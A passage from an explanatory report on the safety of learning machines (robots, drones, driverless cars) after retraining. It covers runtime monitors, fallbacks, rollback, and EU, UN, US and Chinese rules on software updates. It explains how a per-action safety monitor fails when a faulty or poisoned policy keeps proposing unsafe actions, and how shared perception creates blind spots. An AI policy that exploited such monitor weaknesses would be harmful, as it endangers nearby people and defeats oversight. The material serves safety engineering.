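The formula does not depend on the policy. At a distance of 1 metre, it limits speed to 0.9 metres per second, even if a badly retrained or poisoned policy proposes 2. It leaves a proposed speed of 0.5 unchanged.

But the limit protects people only while its inputs are correct, and an update can make them wrong without changing the monitor. Suppose the new policy learns to lift two cartons at once, and the extra weight halves the arm's braking. An arm moving at 0.9 metres per second would then need 1.55 metres of separation, but the worker is only 1 metre away. If the policy learns to carry a long pipe by one end, the other end may be closer to the worker than any part of the robot in the monitor's calculation.

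The separation distance also depends on how fast people are assumed to walk. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people in a small workspace move towards the robot at no more than 0.8 metres per second. With the paper's other values and steady braking, that gives a separation distance of about 0.35 metres, compared with 0.53 metres at a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.

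The 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 makes the separation formulas binding. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard also requires checksums, which reveal whether anyone has altered the safety settings, and protection against unauthorised changes. These measures help keep an update from rewriting the limits, but they would not detect the second carton.

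### What an update must leave alone

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when a safety guarantee survives any change to the policy. Their paper is a draft and purely theoretical. The policy must have no way around the monitor, and the update must not change the estimate of the machine's situation, the calculation of which actions are safe, or the fallback. If that calculation involves no chance, the probability of a safety violation during a run is at most

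Γ + η

Here Γ is the chance that the true situation ever falls outside the estimated range, and η is the remaining chance that the safety argument made at the design stage fails. Neither term depends on the policy. A worse policy triggers the fallback more often, so the machine gets less done, but the limit on risk stays the same.

The condition about the estimate is hard to meet when one neural network both interprets sensor data and controls the machine. If the monitor gets its estimate from that network, retraining the network also changes the estimate, and the guarantee no longer applies.

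Wan and colleagues also identify a common design that fails, in which the monitor tests each proposed action separately. If the monitor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, a policy that proposes ten unsafe actions in turn has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one approved. With 50 proposals, the chance is 92%. An update that makes the policy retry more often could therefore weaken the protection even though the monitor is unchanged. The remedy is for the monitor to first work out the whole set of permitted actions and limit the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. It also must not skip its checks when the policy reports high confidence, because a faulty policy can do so too.

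### Force limits, geofences and emergency braking

Separation limits are meant to prevent contact. Force limits allow contact but keep it gentle enough not to injure. For a collision with a given part of the body, the highest allowed speed is

v_max = F_max / √(kμ), with μ = 1 / (1/m_r + 1/m_h)

where F_max is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of that body part, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. With a limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, and masses of 10 and 40 kilograms, the robot may move at 0.63 metres per second. If the robot's effective mass doubles, the limit falls to 0.48. A force limit suits a rounded gripper much better than a blade, which can cut with very little force.

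A geofence is a boundary that a drone's software must keep it from crossing. The drone has to start braking well before the boundary. At 15 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking of 5 metres per second squared, it needs 30 metres to stop, plus a margin for wind and position errors. The geofence works for any route the policy produces, but it doesn't protect people inside the permitted area.

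Automatic emergency braking protects people in the car's path. A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop from 30 mph and 57 metres from 60 mph. Designers usually make the system wait until a collision is close, because braking hard for no reason can cause a rear-end crash. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes filters that act earlier. Before the car carries out a planned manoeuvre, they check it for collisions and road edges and confirm that a fallback would still be possible.

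| Limit | What it controls | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and separation | Whether the robot can stop before contact | A person the sensor misses, or weaker braking |
| Force | How hard the robot can hit someone | A sharp tool, or a heavier load than expected |
| Geofence | Where the drone can fly | A wrong position reading, or strong wind |
| Emergency braking | Whether the car brakes for something ahead | An undetected obstacle, or too little distance |

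### Shared blind spots

A monitor that relies on the policy's perception can fail at the same moment as the policy. Suppose the policy misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 100. If their errors are independent, about 1 pedestrian in a million is missed by both. If both use the same camera network, the monitor may miss every pedestrian that the policy misses, which raises the rate to 1 in 10,000, 100 times as high.

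Adding identical backups doesn't help, because they share the same software faults. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where such faults are the main concern about backups failing together and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise favours different algorithms or types of sensor. In the Cruise bus crash, a separate monitor that used the rejected laser readings directly might have braked in time.

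Simple monitors also interrupt work more than necessary. A laser scanner that cannot tell a worker from a cart has to slow the robot for both. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) notes that conservative assumptions in standard separation monitoring cause unnecessary halts. Companies therefore have a reason to make the monitor smarter, but this usually means adding a learned model, and the monitor is then no longer simple.

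Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, used neural networks to locate people and adjust a robot's speed. Their best method cut the time for a screw-tightening task by more than 15% compared with a laser scanner. But the recognition method failed to detect a person in some poses, and some distance errors exceeded half a metre at 6 metres from the camera. They tested with only one person and state that theirs is not a certified safety system.

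Himmelsbach and colleagues used a thermal camera to distinguish people from factory vehicles. When the camera detects nothing warm, the monitor leaves out the allowance for a person's movement (S_h), which in their example would reduce the required separation from 2.92 to 1.32 metres. A person mistaken for a vehicle would therefore lose 1.6 metres of protection. The opposite error, such as mistaking a hot motor for a person, only slows the robot. Beyond 2 metres, their wide-angle camera could not reliably distinguish a person from the background.

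Better software cannot remove every such error. Suppose a car sees a box that may be empty cardboard or solid concrete. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the chance that the monitor lets the car drive over concrete, and β is the chance that it refuses to let the car drive over cardboard. The number δ measures how well the sensor readings separate the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If δ is 0.3 and the designers accept an α of 1%, the car must refuse to drive over at least 69% of the empty boxes. It can avoid the dilemma by doing something safe in both cases, such as going around the box, if the next lane is free.

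### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also watch for inputs that differ from the training data (out-of-distribution detection). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads road signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign that was in its training data.

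A detector that compares new images with the training data has a reasonable chance of flagging the first two signs, but the third looks familiar. Forgetting after an update causes the same problem. If a retrained car no longer yields at a crossing, the crossing may still look ordinary. Detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore protects better against new surroundings than against a policy that has become worse in familiar ones.

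Recent results for related monitors, which predict robot failures, are not encouraging. Jadhav and colleagues' monitor did little better than chance in the first ten runs after the robot's policy and task changed. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* reports that some alarm thresholds flagged most runs when starting conditions changed.

Even an accurate detector of unfamiliar scenes raises mostly false alarms if those scenes are rare. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and only 1% of familiar ones, and 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million scenes, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more unfamiliar scenes. It is better for the alarm to slow the car and save a recording than to stop the car in traffic.

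### When stopping is dangerous

A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually brake and hold still, but no single action is safe for a car everywhere. Stopping in its lane may be fine on a quiet street but is dangerous on a freeway. In the San Francisco blackout, stalled robotaxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Pulling over is often better, but the fallback has to find a clear space and steer into it, so it needs much of the perception and planning it was meant to do without.

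Cutting the power is even worse for a machine that needs power to stay up. A drone that loses its motors at 50 metres hits the ground at about 31 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. A drone can instead hover or land under power, but hovering drains the battery and landing requires clear ground. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing while it lowers itself to the floor.

For these machines, the monitor must hand over control while the fallback can still recover. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can recover. For example, a robot might be able to recover from a 5-degree lean but not from a 20-degree one. If engineers can prove recovery only from a small region, the fallback has to take over early and often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*,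 enlarge the region by choosing among several fallback controllers according to the conditions. In their path-following tests for mobile robots, the system stayed safe when they introduced faults and when the main controller was a learned one. Similarly, a car could pull onto the shoulder if there is one, or continue slowly to the next exit if there isn't, but engineers would have to verify each option.

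### Going back to the previous version

Fixed limits restrict what a bad policy can do until a rollback removes it. The machine stores the previous version alongside the new one and returns to it at a safe moment, such as when a car is parked. The machine can trigger the rollback itself if the new software fails to start or responds too slowly. To detect driving faults, the company needs data from the whole fleet. One useful measure is how often the monitor overrides the policy, because this includes dangerous actions the policy proposed that never led to accidents.

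Detecting a bad update can take longer than rolling it back. Suppose 4,000 cars each drive 150 miles a day, and a bad update causes one dangerous event every 10,000 miles. The fleet would have 60 dangerous events a day. If the company takes 12 hours to notice the problem, about 30 will have happened before the rollback begins.

The old version may no longer suit the cars, even if it was safe when they last used it. It may not be able to read a new map format, or it may be calibrated for a camera that a mechanic has since replaced. If a city has introduced a new rule for bus lanes, the old software will break that rule. Going back also restores every fault that the update fixed. Storing matching maps and calibrations with each version solves part of the problem, but it doesn't help when the roads themselves have changed. Cars that block old versions, to stop attackers from resending them,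 also need a newly signed instruction before they can go back.

Rollback is harder in a fleet that learns continuously. The previous version may be only a minute old and have the same fault, so the company has to keep an older, tested version. It must also remove the recordings that caused the fault from the training data, or retraining may bring the fault back.

The fleets described so far show little about how well rollback works. Robots in *SOP* received new weights within tens of seconds and could probably receive old ones just as fast, but that speed doesn't show how well they would recover from a bad version. Waymo responded to its recalled faults with restrictions and new software. It fixed the school-bus regression with a hotfix, which reached the last car 56 days after the first known incident. Returning to the release from before mid-September might have been quicker, but it might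 also have brought back other faults.

A company could test rollback by giving some of its machines a version with a harmless flaw, such as signalling slightly too early, without telling the staff who monitor the fleet. It could then measure how long the staff take to notice, how many machines return to the old version without help, and whether the old version still passes its original safety tests with the current maps and sensors.

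## What does the law require when a machine changes after sale?

Most product-safety law provides for a single assessment of a machine, before it goes on sale. Retraining changes the machine afterwards, so the law has to distinguish changes that need a new assessment from those that don't. In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs type approval, a government authority's decision that a type of vehicle meets the rules. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and recall them if they prove unsafe. Robots, drones and weapons each have separate rules. In nearly all these systems, the manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update matters.

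### Updates to approved cars

Under a UN agreement from 1958, countries that apply the same UN vehicle regulation accept one another's approvals. Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates. An authority first audits the carmaker's software update management system, meaning its procedures for planning, testing, recording and delivering updates, and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The carmaker then goes through roughly the same steps for every update:

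1. It identifies the cars that will receive the update and checks that the new software works with their hardware and other software.
2. It assesses whether the update affects any system that needed approval, or adds or changes a function.
3. If the update affects an approved system, the carmaker takes it to the authority, which can extend the approval or require a new one.
4. It records its reasoning, tells owners about the update and sends it.

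A car must have enough power to finish an over-the-air installation. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. An update could meet both requirements and still install a retrained policy that makes the car drive past stopped school buses, so protection against a bad policy depends on the second and third steps.

Regulation No. 155 follows the same pattern for cybersecurity. An authority certifies the carmaker's procedures, and the carmaker assesses the risks to each type of vehicle, including attacks on its servers and on the update process. Authorities can also comment on one another's work. Under guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, an authority should upload its cybersecurity information to a shared UN database at least 14 days before it grants a first approval. It should repeat the upload when it changes its assessment methods, but not whenever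 a carmaker changes its software.

Securing the delivery of an update does little to protect the data used to train it. In 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert from OICA, the international carmakers' association, told a UN working party that "poisoned data" was a major issue to address.

Regulators and industry also disagree about who should issue the certificates. Under a 2026 proposal, the authority that approves a vehicle would also have to certify the manufacturer's management systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, OICA and two other industry associations object that several authorities would then have to approve the same system. They also ask what would happen to the other certificates if someone successfully challenged one.

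### The driverless-vehicle rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first worldwide rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. The rules exist in two versions. Draft Regulation No. 185 is for countries in the 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in a separate 1998 agreement, which decide how much of the regulation to put into national law.

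Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) adds that they must test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and submit a safety case showing that the system can do the whole driving task safely. After release, they have to monitor how the cars perform and report the results.

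In a session recorded in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend more on these duties than on fixed tests with pass marks. This suits software that changes, because a safety case has to address whatever an update changed, while fixed tests would give carmakers a reason to retrain a model until it passed them. But an authority that relies on a safety case also relies on the manufacturer to have thought of the right hazards, and the hazard behind the school-bus regression was easy to miss.

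Parts of Regulation 185 also need correcting. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements that had no specific assessment provisions and assessment provisions that matched no requirement, as GlobalAutoRegs records. The regulation requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, which is a higher standard than the human average in Waymo's crash comparisons. However, a July 2026 proposal for the guidance describes this standard as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it.

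In-service monitoring could reveal a bad update before crashes accumulate. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A manufacturer could therefore notice within days if cars began following other vehicles more closely after an update, but neither measure would reveal that the cars had started to ignore a school bus's stop arm.

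Regulation 185 was not yet binding in November 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it becomes law after six months, in late January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the agreement's parties object. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which does not fit this timetable. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date for a guide to interpreting the rules, so authorities could receive their first applications before they have agreed guidance on what counts as sufficient evidence.

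The European Union already approves driverless vehicles under its own rules, but only in small numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) describes a scheme, open since 2022, that limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. At that rate, a fleet the size of Waymo's would take nearly three years to register as one type. The 2026 regulation begins to lift the limit for cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. The operating manual for such a system must include a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. That process covers a new ramp in a car park, for instance, but not the retraining of a model that continues to work in the same conditions.

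### Which retrained models need a new approval?

UN vehicle regulations routinely require manufacturers to tell the approval authority when they modify an approved type. The authority decides whether the effects are small enough for the approval to stand. Engineers can usually say what has changed when they fit a new brake disc, but retraining a model may alter millions of weights by tiny amounts, in ways that make it impossible for anyone to list the resulting changes in behaviour.

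UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024, WP.29/1182) recommends that updates to AI functions not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes, and that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment. The guidance is not binding. An early draft was called a resolution, but the working party retitled it a "guidance document" to reflect its level of maturity. Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse it at that stage.

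Much depends on how "significantly" is interpreted. In Li and colleagues' driving simulations, some updates hardly moved the overall pass rate but changed the result in more than a quarter of the scenarios outside the group the system was learning. A carmaker judging by the pass rate could call such an update insignificant, while an authority that counted changed results could call it significant.

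In 2022, carmakers seemed to accept strict rules for software updates. UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that the expert from OICA, the international carmakers' association, supported approval before deployment, under Regulation 156, for every new version of AI software that is relevant to type approval. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, wanted companies to freeze and test such software first, and later suggested banning online learning in cars.

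By contrast, a Dutch proposal from October 2026 would have authorities assess a manufacturer's AI management system, which covers its data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring, and would avoid new approvals for individual model updates (GlobalAutoRegs). For a carmaker that retrains every month, this could replace up to 36 approvals over three years with an audit of its procedures.

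Auditing procedures instead of approving each version makes most sense if authorities lack the staff to examine each one properly, because 36 hurried approvals may protect people less than one thorough audit. But good procedures can still produce a bad release. Waymo had a safety committee, validated its software and installed it in stages, yet its cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the fix. An audit might well have found its procedures satisfactory.

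The UN group has deferred the question of the threshold to its second phase of work. The topics for that phase include "system updates and thresholds", "software parameter adaptation" and end-to-end AI, in which one model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the car's path. Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements, because it is hard to see how they make decisions, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of an accident.

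The first meeting of the second phase is due in December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. A separate UN group on AI in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027. So for about two years, national authorities may have to decide for themselves how much retraining an approval can cover. A carmaker could reasonably prefer to apply to the most lenient authority.

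### Self-certification and recall in the United States

In the United States, no authority approves a car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards. These cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but don't include a driving test for driverless systems. A company can therefore send out a retrained driving policy without asking NHTSA. It may not knowingly disable equipment the standards require, so an update that switched off the airbags would be illegal. An update that made the car worse at yielding would generally become a federal matter only if it amounted to a safety defect.

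Once a manufacturer decides that a car has a safety defect, it has five working days to notify NHTSA, and it must provide a remedy free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. Waymo's recalls followed this route, which requires no approval of the corrected software before the cars receive it. This makes urgent fixes quicker, but an inadequate fix can reach the whole fleet before an outsider has examined it.

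Crash reports are therefore more important in the United States than in a country where an authority checks the software first. In 2026, NHTSA asked for permission to reinstate its crash-reporting requirements for three years, with changes meant to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. Companies have to report which update preceded a rise in minor incidents only if the requirements include it, so a shorter form could make regressions harder to trace, depending on which details NHTSA drops.

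NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and improvements after deployment. The public can comment until at least July 2027. The guidance could influence what careful companies do, but NHTSA could not enforce it as a standard.

The global version of the UN rules might create binding duties, but the June vote did not by itself change what an American company must do before sending an update. The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement, whose members are expected to begin putting some or all of a new global regulation into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that finds it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason. NHTSA asked for comments on whether the draft conflicts with existing US standards.

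States have some control because they can set permit conditions before driverless cars operate there. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, which NHTSA had not done. A company whose cars cross state lines may face different conditions in each state.

### Prior permission in China

China controls some updates before owners receive them. Under a 2021 policy from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), carmakers file over-the-air updates with the ministry and report changes to safety-related technical parameters in advance. They need approval to add or change automated-driving functions through an update. In a February 2025 notice, MIIT and the market regulator tightened these controls and linked them more closely to recalls. A mandatory national standard on software updates, similar in purpose to Regulation 156, has applied to new vehicle types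 since January 2026.

The policy's wording would cover a retrained driving model if it "changes" an automated-driving function. A strict reading would require approval for every new set of weights, while a looser one would exempt retraining that doesn't change the function's stated purpose or limits. The word "significantly" in the UN guidance raises the same difficulty, but here a ministry can refuse permission.

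China is also preparing a national regulation on automated driving. According to UNECE, China's representative told the UN working party that the regulation would build on the draft global rules and add more detailed provisions. China's authorities can act quickly after a failure, as when they suspended new Level 4 permits following the stoppage in Wuhan.

Under the Chinese approach, an official can stop a bad release that a company has judged harmless, but waiting for approval also delays updates that correct dangerous faults. If a fault causes one collision every three days and approval takes 21 days, about seven more collisions would occur during the wait if the cars kept driving normally. Restricting where the cars drive could prevent most of these collisions, which is a reason to let companies restrict a function immediately and require approval only to restore it.

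### Learning robots under the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply to industrial robots and most other machines from 20 January 2027. (The Parliament's summary gives 14 January, but it predates a correction to the text.) It replaces a directive from 2006. A manufacturer must show that its machine meets a list of essential health and safety requirements before putting a CE mark on it. A company that builds robots only for its own warehouse also counts as a manufacturer.

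For most machines, manufacturers can make this assessment themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that need an independent assessment, and two of them concern machine learning. Those two cover systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, whether they are sold separately as safety components or built into a machine. National governments authorise organisations, called notified bodies, to carry out the independent assessments.

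The words "safety function" make these categories much narrower than they first seem. A robot might use one learned policy to pack phones and a separate learned model to watch for people and stop the arm. The second model performs a safety function, so it may need a notified body's assessment. The packing policy does not, even though it controls every movement. When the safety system is built into the robot, the compulsory assessment covers only that system. This division makes sense if the safety system can contain any mistake the policy makes. It makes less sense when retraining the policy changes the conditions that the safety system relies on, as when an arm learns to lift two cartons and then needs twice the distance to brake.

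Annex III of the Regulation contains the essential requirements, and several apply to control systems that can evolve:

- The risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution as well as those present on the day of sale.
- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation.
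- The machine must record data on safety-related decisions by its safety software, and the manufacturer must be able to keep those data for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The law also requires a log of the safety software versions installed after sale, which must be available for five years after each installation. An investigator could use the log to establish which version was running when someone was hurt.

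Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, describes these duties as limits on self-learning meant to prevent unauthorised or unexpected behaviour. They come close to forbidding some of the methods in the AgiBot experiments, in which robots received new weights that had not been tested first. A manufacturer could still use such a method if it could prove that fixed limits on speed, force and space would keep every possible policy safe, including policies nobody has seen yet. The experiments themselves may fall outside the law, which excludes machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories.

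### When retraining becomes a "substantial modification"

A machine needs a new assessment if someone makes a "substantial modification" to it. A change fits that definition if it meets three conditions. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it. It must affect safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. And it must require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

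The table applies the definition literally to four hypothetical changes to a robot arm.

| Change | Planned by the manufacturer? | Raises a risk? | Needs the added protection? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the policy every month, as its original documents describe | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | No |
| The owner retrains the arm to move twice as fast, and has to add a scanner and alter the safety controller | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
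| The owner's retraining makes the arm pass closer to people, but the existing scanner still stops it in time | No | Yes | No | No |
| The owner's retraining makes the arm drop more parcels into a closed bin | No | No | No | No |

In the second case, the owner takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the modification and must have it assessed. But the owner has to recognise that these duties apply, and a factory that adjusts a robot with another supplier's software may think of it as routine tuning.

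The first row contains the larger gap. A manufacturer that plans from the start to retrain its robots can keep doing so without ever making a substantial modification, even if one of the updates raises a risk. The original risk assessment must still cover the planned changes, and the robot must continue to meet the essential requirements. But the definition sets no minimum level of detail for the plan. Even "The model will improve through use" is a plan, though a vague one. A more useful plan would set a maximum speed, a fixed working area, the tests each version must pass and the kinds of data allowed in training.

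The certified regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues would fit this definition well. A manufacturer could present a region at the first assessment and prove that every model inside it meets a chosen requirement. Retraining within the region would then be a planned change, and a model that left the region would clearly need to go back to the assessor. For now, the method works only on small networks or the last layers of larger ones.

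### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether thousands of ordinary vision systems need an independent assessment. Most learned models in machines stop learning before sale. If the term covers only models that continue to learn in service, a manufacturer could do its own assessment of a person detector whose model is fixed before sale.

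The ordinary meaning of the words supports that narrower view, since a model with fixed weights does not evolve. A comparison with the EU's AI Act also supports it, because the Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which makes later learning optional. Mahler notes that the Machinery Regulation avoids the term "AI" and uses descriptions such as self-evolving behaviour instead. If its drafters had wanted to include every learned model, they could have chosen words that did not suggest continuing change.

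Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the broader view. It says a frozen model counts because its behaviour came from learning and remains unpredictable after the learning stops. Intertek sells such assessments and would gain customers if regulators agreed, but its argument still deserves attention. Few manufacturers would let a system that protects people's hands keep learning while in use, so under the narrower view the compulsory assessment would cover very few products. An opaque network that misses people in unusual poses could be exempt.

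Fleet learning makes the narrower view harder to defend. In *SOP*, each robot's model stayed frozen for a few minutes at a time while the learning took place on a server. If a safety function worked this way, a manufacturer might claim that no robot was self-evolving, even though the fleet's behaviour changed all day. Treating the machine and the server that trains it as one system avoids this result without classifying every frozen model as self-evolving.

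Until a court or the European Commission settles the matter, cautious manufacturers will probably seek an assessment for any learned safety function, whichever view they prefer. Spending time and money on an unnecessary assessment is a smaller risk than skipping a required one, which could make every robot of that type illegal to sell.

Under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after sale do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This is stricter than the Machinery Regulation's "foreseen or planned", because the plan must be in documents that an assessor can see. As enacted in 2024, the Act treated an AI safety component in a machine as high-risk if the machine needed a third-party assessment, so the dispute over frozen models affected both laws. Amendments in July 2026 postponed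 the Act's high-risk duties until at least December 2027. Until then, the Machinery Regulation is the main EU law on a factory robot's learned safety functions.

### Drones and aircraft that learn

The designer of a certified aircraft classes each change to it as major or minor according to its effect on airworthiness. A major change needs the aviation authority's approval, while an approved design organisation can often approve a minor one itself. Retraining a model is hard to class in advance, because a small change in the model's weights may have a large effect on its behaviour in one kind of weather.

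The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to write rules for learned systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them and is trained by supervised or unsupervised learning. EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later, so the proposal does not yet cover a policy like the one that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion. A supervised model could finish training before approval or keep learning from new labels in service, so the list of learning types does not by itself settle whether a drone may learn between flights.

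A fully autonomous drone also falls outside the first proposal's two levels. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, an earlier concept paper, leaves "advanced automation" to a third level that EASA planned to address separately. The paper gives companies an early idea of what EASA may expect and can support an application until formal rules exist, but EASA states that it is not definitive guidance. A second proposal, due in 2026, is meant to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

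The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates learned systems, which finish training before they enter service, from learning systems, which keep changing during use. An authority can test a learned system, approve that version and treat the next one as a design change. A drone fleet that receives new weights every month is a series of learned systems. If the drones update themselves in flight, they are learning systems, and the version the authority tested may no longer exist by the second flight. The authority would have to approve the learning process and the limits around it instead.

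Most small drones never face this kind of review. Under the standard US rule, they need no airworthiness certificate. In the EU, low-risk flights need no individual authorisation, while riskier ones generally need permission from a national authority, which considers the operation as well as the drone. If an operator told the authority that its drone keeps 30 metres from people, and retraining reduces that to 10, the permission is based on a false assumption. The operator has to notice the change and report it, even though the aircraft looks the same.

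### Military machines

The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed for military or police purposes, so an ordinary factory arm is still covered when an army buys it. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes. Military robots are therefore subject mainly to each country's own safety tests and to international rules about weapons.

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a country to review any new weapon it develops or acquires and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention retraining or define when a changed weapon counts as new. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a 2006 guide, interprets the duty as covering weapons that a country modifies after an earlier review. Under that interpretation, retraining a drone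 to recognise a new kind of target would require another review, because it changes what the drone may attack. Retraining it to fly more steadily in wind probably would not, unless this also changed where its weapons land.

The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts its own legal reviews. If a system changes after its initial operational tests, the 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, calls for further testing, including regression tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. The directive is more specific about software than Article 36, but the department that wants the weapon also judges the test results. No outside body approves the retrained version under either set of rules.

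### What triggers a new approval, and who decides

The table covers changes to machines already in service. "First decision" means the judgement about whether a change needs any outside review.

| Sector | What triggers a new approval or review | Who makes the first decision | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars under UN type approval | An update that affects an approved system; the threshold for retrained driving models is unsettled | The carmaker | The approval authority |
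| Cars in the United States | No federal approval before an update; a safety defect leads to a recall | The carmaker | NHTSA, subject to the courts; states control their own permits |
| Cars in China | Adding or changing an automated-driving function | The carmaker | MIIT |
| Industrial robots in the EU | A substantial modification, which excludes changes the manufacturer foresaw or planned | Whoever changes the robot | A notified body where its assessment is compulsory, with national authorities supervising the market |
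| Certified aircraft and drones | A major design change | The designer | The aviation authority |
| Small drones | Often nothing; in the EU, a change that undermines an operating permission | The operator | The national aviation authority, where the flight needs permission |
| Weapons | A new weapon and, on the Red Cross's interpretation, a modified one | The armed forces or defence ministry | The same government |

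## What does human review of an update add, and when could it be dropped?

Under most of these laws, the manufacturer decides whether an update needs outside approval, so the person best placed to stop a bad release usually works for the company. Regulators, developers and safety engineers disagree about whether that person should have to review every new version before its release.

### The UN debate on online learning

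In May 2023, a UN working party on automated vehicles discussed *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper from CLEPA and OICA, which represent Europe's car-parts suppliers and the world's carmakers. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union praised it for describing the good practice of developing, testing, freezing and then deploying software, and advised the working party to consider a general ban on online learning in vehicles. France's expert welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it, while Japan's expert raised concerns about the technology after deployment.

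Guichard (2021), the working party's secretary, had already shown on a slide a cycle of training the system, freezing it, testing and validating it, and deploying the approved version. According to GlobalAutoRegs, FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, later welcomed what it called the governments' position that online learning "should not be allowed for the moment", which is firmer than advice to consider a ban.

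The roboticist Alan Winfield explained in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017) that safety certification assumes the certified system will never change, so learning invalidates the certificate. This is why aircraft autopilots don't learn.

Updates are easier to test when a fleet learns centrally than when each car learns on its own. CLEPA's expert drew this distinction in a 2021 discussion of Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021). If 4,000 cars each learn from their own trips, there will soon be 4,000 different models, too many to test, whereas central learning produces one new model at a time. Russia's expert thought it impossible to verify the performance of AI systems and wanted audits to deal with the risks. CLEPA's expert disagreed, citing statistical methods and black-box tests, which examine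 what a system does without looking inside it. If Russia's expert were right, freezing a model would achieve little, because nobody could validate the frozen version either.

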